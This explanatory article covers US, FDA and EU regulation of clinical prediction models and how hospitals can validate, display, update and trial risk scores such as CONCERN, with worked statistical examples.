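A hospital choosing a sepsis alert or a readmission score needs to know which patients the developers used, what outcome they predicted and how the model performed elsewhere. In the US, a federal rule that requires vendors to supply this information is about to lapse. Since January 2025, certified health record software has had to give its users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). This "model card" covers the tool's developer, funder, intended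 patients, known limits, data, validation and monitoring plans.

In October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, abolished the model card requirement and developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) takes effect 60 days after publication, on 27 December 2026, with a few provisions following on 1 January. The final rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria, down from 34 in the original proposal. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC justified the proposal to drop the model card by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility.

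ONC has a point about usefulness at the bedside, because a busy doctor is unlikely to open a list of 31 facts, and the facts describe the model, not the estimate for one patient. But the hospital needs them before it buys the model, and it will now have to write them into the contract.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some of this software as medical devices. A 2016 law exempts decision support that meets four criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) discusses. Two of them are that the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and that clinicians must be able to review the basis for a recommendation so that they need not rely mainly on the software. The FDA's current guidance, dated 6 January 2026, is somewhat looser than the 2022 version. The agency no longer intends to enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that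 gives a single recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA does not define this phrase. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual that the FDA made such changes without seeking public comment.

None of the four criteria concerns how precise an estimate is for one patient. A doctor could review the basis for a score in the ordinary sense, by seeing every input and its weight, without learning that the estimate effectively rests on data from a dozen similar patients.

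The European Union's AI Act will also require makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep logs, tell users how accurate each system is and design it so that people can oversee it. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety law covers, such as medical devices.

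Published studies can fill some of the gaps. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for reporting prediction models, researchers should report confidence intervals for performance figures, including in key subgroups, and enough detail for others to apply the model. The checklist has no separate item on the uncertainty of each patient's estimate. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for appraising such studies, has 16 questions about a model's development and 18 about its evaluation. They are grouped under participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis, with no separate heading for individual uncertainty. Riley and colleagues think appraisers should still consider this uncertainty, and should rate a model as at high risk of bias if its individual estimates are very uncertain, especially if it lacks good external validation.

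A buyer can also ask how the developers chose their sample size. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Importance of sample size on the quality and utility*, report that most AI studies give no reason for theirs. The usual minimum sample size limits overfitting and gives a precise estimate of overall risk, but precise estimates for individual patients may take considerably more people. In an example from Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, the minimum for a model of breast cancer recurrence is 355 women, about 126 of them with a recurrence.

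### Testing the tool on local patients

Before clinicians start using a tool, a hospital can run it silently. The software calculates estimates for current patients without showing them to anyone, and the hospital later compares the estimates with the patients' outcomes. This is the last chance to measure the model's performance before its scores change anyone's treatment.

Suppose the hospital sees 2,000 patients in that time and 100 have the event. The ratio of observed to predicted events then has a 95% margin of error of about 20%, which is small enough to detect a model that overestimates risk by half. But a group of 100 patients with the same event rate would have about five events and a margin of about 85%. Local validation can therefore reassure a hospital about the model's performance for typical patients while leaving it almost untested for rarer ones, unless several hospitals pool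 their data.

A doctor can also get an interval from validation data when the developers have published only an equation. Riley and colleagues illustrate this with a breast cancer model. Among women with an estimated recurrence risk of 80%, the interval for the actual rate ran from 78% to 100%. Among those with an estimate of 20%, it ran from about 25% to 45%, which excludes the estimate and suggests the model needs recalibrating. Each interval applies to every woman with the same estimate, so it is less personal than one based on a woman's own characteristics.

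### What the doctor sees with the number

A risk of 17% is hard to use without knowing which outcome it refers to, by when and under which treatment. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in two US health systems that shows a green, yellow or red icon next to each patient's name. The software updates the icon every hour to predict deterioration over the next 24 hours. In developing the model, the researchers counted cardiac arrest, sepsis, death, emergency calls to a rapid response team and transfers to intensive care as deterioration. Staff decide on those calls and transfers, so a red icon is partly a prediction that staff will act.

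A clearer display would give the outcome, when the prediction period starts and ends, and the treatment the prediction assumes, which for most models is current care. It should also give the date of each measurement behind the estimate and name important facts the model never uses. A doctor who has just read a new scan can then tell whether the estimate already includes it, which she needs to know before overriding the model.

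The hospital also needs a rule for when to recalculate a patient's risk. It should do so when new results arrive or treatment changes, and a 24-hour prediction from yesterday morning should no longer be displayed. Recalculating more often can cause false alerts, because each new estimate may cross the alert threshold by chance. Suppose a patient's risk is steady at 8%, the alert threshold is 10%, and each hourly estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Any one estimate has a 2.3% chance of reaching 10%, but the chance of at least one false alert over 24 hours is 42%.

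Requiring two high estimates in a row would cut that to about 1%, but it would delay the alert by an hour when a patient really is getting worse. Both figures assume that errors are independent from hour to hour. In practice, successive estimates share most of their inputs, so there would be fewer separate false alerts, but a second high estimate would be weaker confirmation of the first.

### When to give no estimate

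A tool should sometimes abstain from giving an estimate, for instance when a key measurement is missing or the patient is unlike those in the development data. CONCERN shows no score during a patient's first 24 hours in hospital. Doctors also should not use QRISK3 for people with type 1 diabetes, but NICE's guidance already counts these patients as high-risk.

The proposal to withhold any estimate with an effective sample size below 10 is easy to apply if the developers supply that figure, but it ignores how the estimate compares with the treatment threshold. At a hospital that treats patients whose risk is above 10%, the rule would withhold an estimate of 60% with an effective sample size of 8. The standard error is 17 percentage points, so this estimate is almost three standard errors above the threshold, and the evidence favours treatment. The rule would allow an estimate of exactly 10%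 with an effective sample size of 100, although that patient's risk is about as likely to be below the threshold as above it.

An alternative is to check whether the interval includes the threshold. Riley and colleagues describe researchers who did this for patients starting chemotherapy, using a 20% risk of needing acute care as the threshold. If a patient's interval included 20%, the researchers advised getting more information before classifying the patient as high or low risk. This seems a better basis for abstaining when a further test is available. If no further test is available, a doctor still has to decide, and an imprecise estimate may be better than none.

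Abstention can also raise a tool's reported accuracy without improving decisions. Suppose a tool gives the right recommendation for 90% of 950 typical patients and 60% of 50 unusual ones, or 88.5% overall. If it abstains for the unusual patients, its reported accuracy rises to 90%. If doctors on their own are right about 70% of the unusual patients, the share of correct decisions across all 1,000 patients also rises, to 89%. But if the doctors are right about only half of the unusual patients, that share falls to 88%. A hospital should therefore judge the tool on all its patients, including those for whom it gave no estimate.

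Patients without an estimate will often be from groups that medical research has already neglected, because the development data included few people like them. They could lose access to referrals or drugs that require a score. Clinicians may also take a missing prediction as a sign that nothing is wrong, as they seemed to do in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. So the software should show why it abstained and what to do next, such as calling a named specialist. The hospital should also count abstentions by age, sex, ethnicity and diagnosis.

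### Telling patients how uncertain an estimate is

Some tools already display an interval around the predicted risk. CRASH, which predicts the outcome of a head injury, gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval from 48% to 69%. IMPACT, another head injury model, gives only a single number.

Riley and colleagues want every developer to quantify this uncertainty. Doing so shows how strong the evidence is, whether estimates are much less reliable for some groups than for others, and whether to look for more information before deciding. They also want doctors to have an answer when a patient asks, "How sure are you?" But they do not recommend showing the interval to every patient by default. Being told that 30 of 100 similar people will die within five years is already difficult, since nobody knows who the 30 are, and a range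 around the 30 adds a second kind of uncertainty.

The evidence on how patients respond to uncertainty in their predicted risk is mixed and rather thin. An international group that sets standards for patient decision aids advises caution because such uncertainty may be "psychologically aversive and difficult to understand". A review by Politi and colleagues concluded that responses depend on the person and on how the doctor presents the information. The patient groups that Riley and colleagues consulted generally wanted to know. A member of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, remembered a consultant giving a 70% chance of survival and thought an interval might have led to different treatment, but accepted that some families would rather not know.

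People who join such groups probably want more information than most patients do, and their wanting an interval doesn't show that it improves decisions. It would be sensible to give doctors the interval routinely and to offer it to patients when it could affect their choice. Riley and colleagues give the example of a man with a 0.5% risk of prostate cancer and an interval from 0.1% to 10%. At 85 and in poor health, he might be comfortable declining a biopsy, while at 40 he might want another test.

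Intervals around a patient's predicted risk usually cover only the uncertainty from the sample, which can be a small part of the total, as in the ovarian tumour experiment. A patient or doctor who sees a narrow interval may conclude that the risk is known far more exactly than it is.

### Monitoring the model and updating it

When treatment works for the patients a model flags, an accurate model can seem to overestimate risk, and regular refitting can then make its recommendations alternate between treatment and no treatment. Suppose the treatment threshold is 15%, and treatment halves the risk of patients who would otherwise have a 20% risk. If the hospital refits the model every year to the latest outcomes, next year's version will predict a 10% risk for similar patients, and they will go untreated. Their event rate will return to 20%, and the following year's version will recommend treatment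 again.

To avoid this, the hospital has to record who was treated and when, and account for treatment before refitting the model. If it is unclear whether an alert helps, the hospital could also withhold it from a small random share of patients to keep a comparison group. Changes in the inputs are easier to monitor. If a laboratory replaces a machine and every creatinine reading rises by 5%, the hospital can see this within days, long before there are enough outcomes to check calibration.

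Even a justified update creates a problem for patients who return. If a health service replaced QRISK3 with QR4, tens of thousands of people would cross the 10% threshold overnight without any change in their health. To separate the causes, the hospital can keep the old version and run it once more on the new data. Write f₁ and f₂ for the old and new versions, and x₁ and x₂ for the patient's old and new data. Then

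f₂(x₂) − f₁(x₁) = [f₁(x₂) − f₁(x₁)] + [f₂(x₂) − f₁(x₂)]

The first bracket is the change due to the patient, and the second is the change due to the model. Suppose a woman's estimated risk was 12% last year and is 9% today, but the old version of the model would have given 14% today. Her new measurements raised the estimate by 2 percentage points, and the model update lowered it by 5.

The split between the model update and the patient depends somewhat on the order in which the two changes are counted. If the new version gives 8% for last year's data, it is equally valid to say that the update lowered the estimate by 4 points and changes in the patient raised it by 1. The hospital should choose one order and use it consistently. The record for each estimate should include the model version, the input values with their dates, current treatments and the reason for recalculating, such as a new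 result, a corrected entry or a model update. For models that simulate random futures, it should also include the random seed, because a different seed can change the estimate even if the patient and the model stay the same.

### Trials of tools in use

An accurate, well-maintained score may still not help patients, and the direct way to find out is a randomised trial. Rossetti and colleagues tested CONCERN on 74 wards and intensive care units in four hospitals between 2020 and 2022. Staff on 37 of these units, chosen at random, saw the icon. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays and excluded patients who were receiving palliative care or had declined resuscitation.

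| Outcome | Units with the score | Units without it | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |

Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly. The researchers first reported that hospital stays were 11% shorter with the score, but later corrected this to about 4% (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*).

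A one-third reduction in deaths would be a remarkably large effect for displaying a coloured icon, and there are reasons for caution. The analysis followed patients only until their first event, so a patient who was unexpectedly transferred to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer, not a death. The adjusted ratios imply about 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers than expected in the units with the score. Uncounted deaths may explain part of the reduction, but they could explain all of it only if nearly all the extra transferred patients died. Patients also moved between units with and without the score, often because their condition had changed, so chance did not fully determine who was exposed to the score.

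CONCERN relies mainly on how often and when nurses record observations, because nurses check patients more closely when they are worried. Its icon is meant to pass one nurse's worry on to the whole team, so its reliance on staff suspicion is intended, whereas in a sepsis alert it would be a weakness. The trial therefore can't separate the value of the prediction from that of better communication, and a phone call from the nurse might have worked as well.

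Other trials have been less encouraging. Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 randomised trials of systems for detecting deterioration outside intensive care. For systems based on prediction models, the pooled odds ratio for death was 1.22, with an interval from 0.61 to 2.31, so the effect could be a large benefit or a large harm. That estimate did not include CONCERN. One of the trials tested CoMET, which continuously updates a display of risk using data from bedside monitors. Staff tended to move patients who seemed sicker into the beds with the display, which undid much of the randomisation.

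The choice of outcome matters too. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) reported a non-randomised study of 9,938 patients at one US hospital in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. A deterioration model and the response it triggered were associated with a drop of 10.4 percentage points in a combined outcome of rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. By that measure, the extra transfers in the CONCERN trial would count against the score, although they may be how it saved lives.

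Trials like CONCERN estimate the average effect of showing scores to a unit's staff. Their results can justify installing a tool, but they can't show which patients the score helped or whether recalculating it every hour was better than calculating it once. To test updating, researchers could calculate an admission estimate and a current one for every patient, then randomly choose which one the doctor sees. Only patients whose two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold would get different recommendations, so the trial could enrol just those patients and compare their outcomes.
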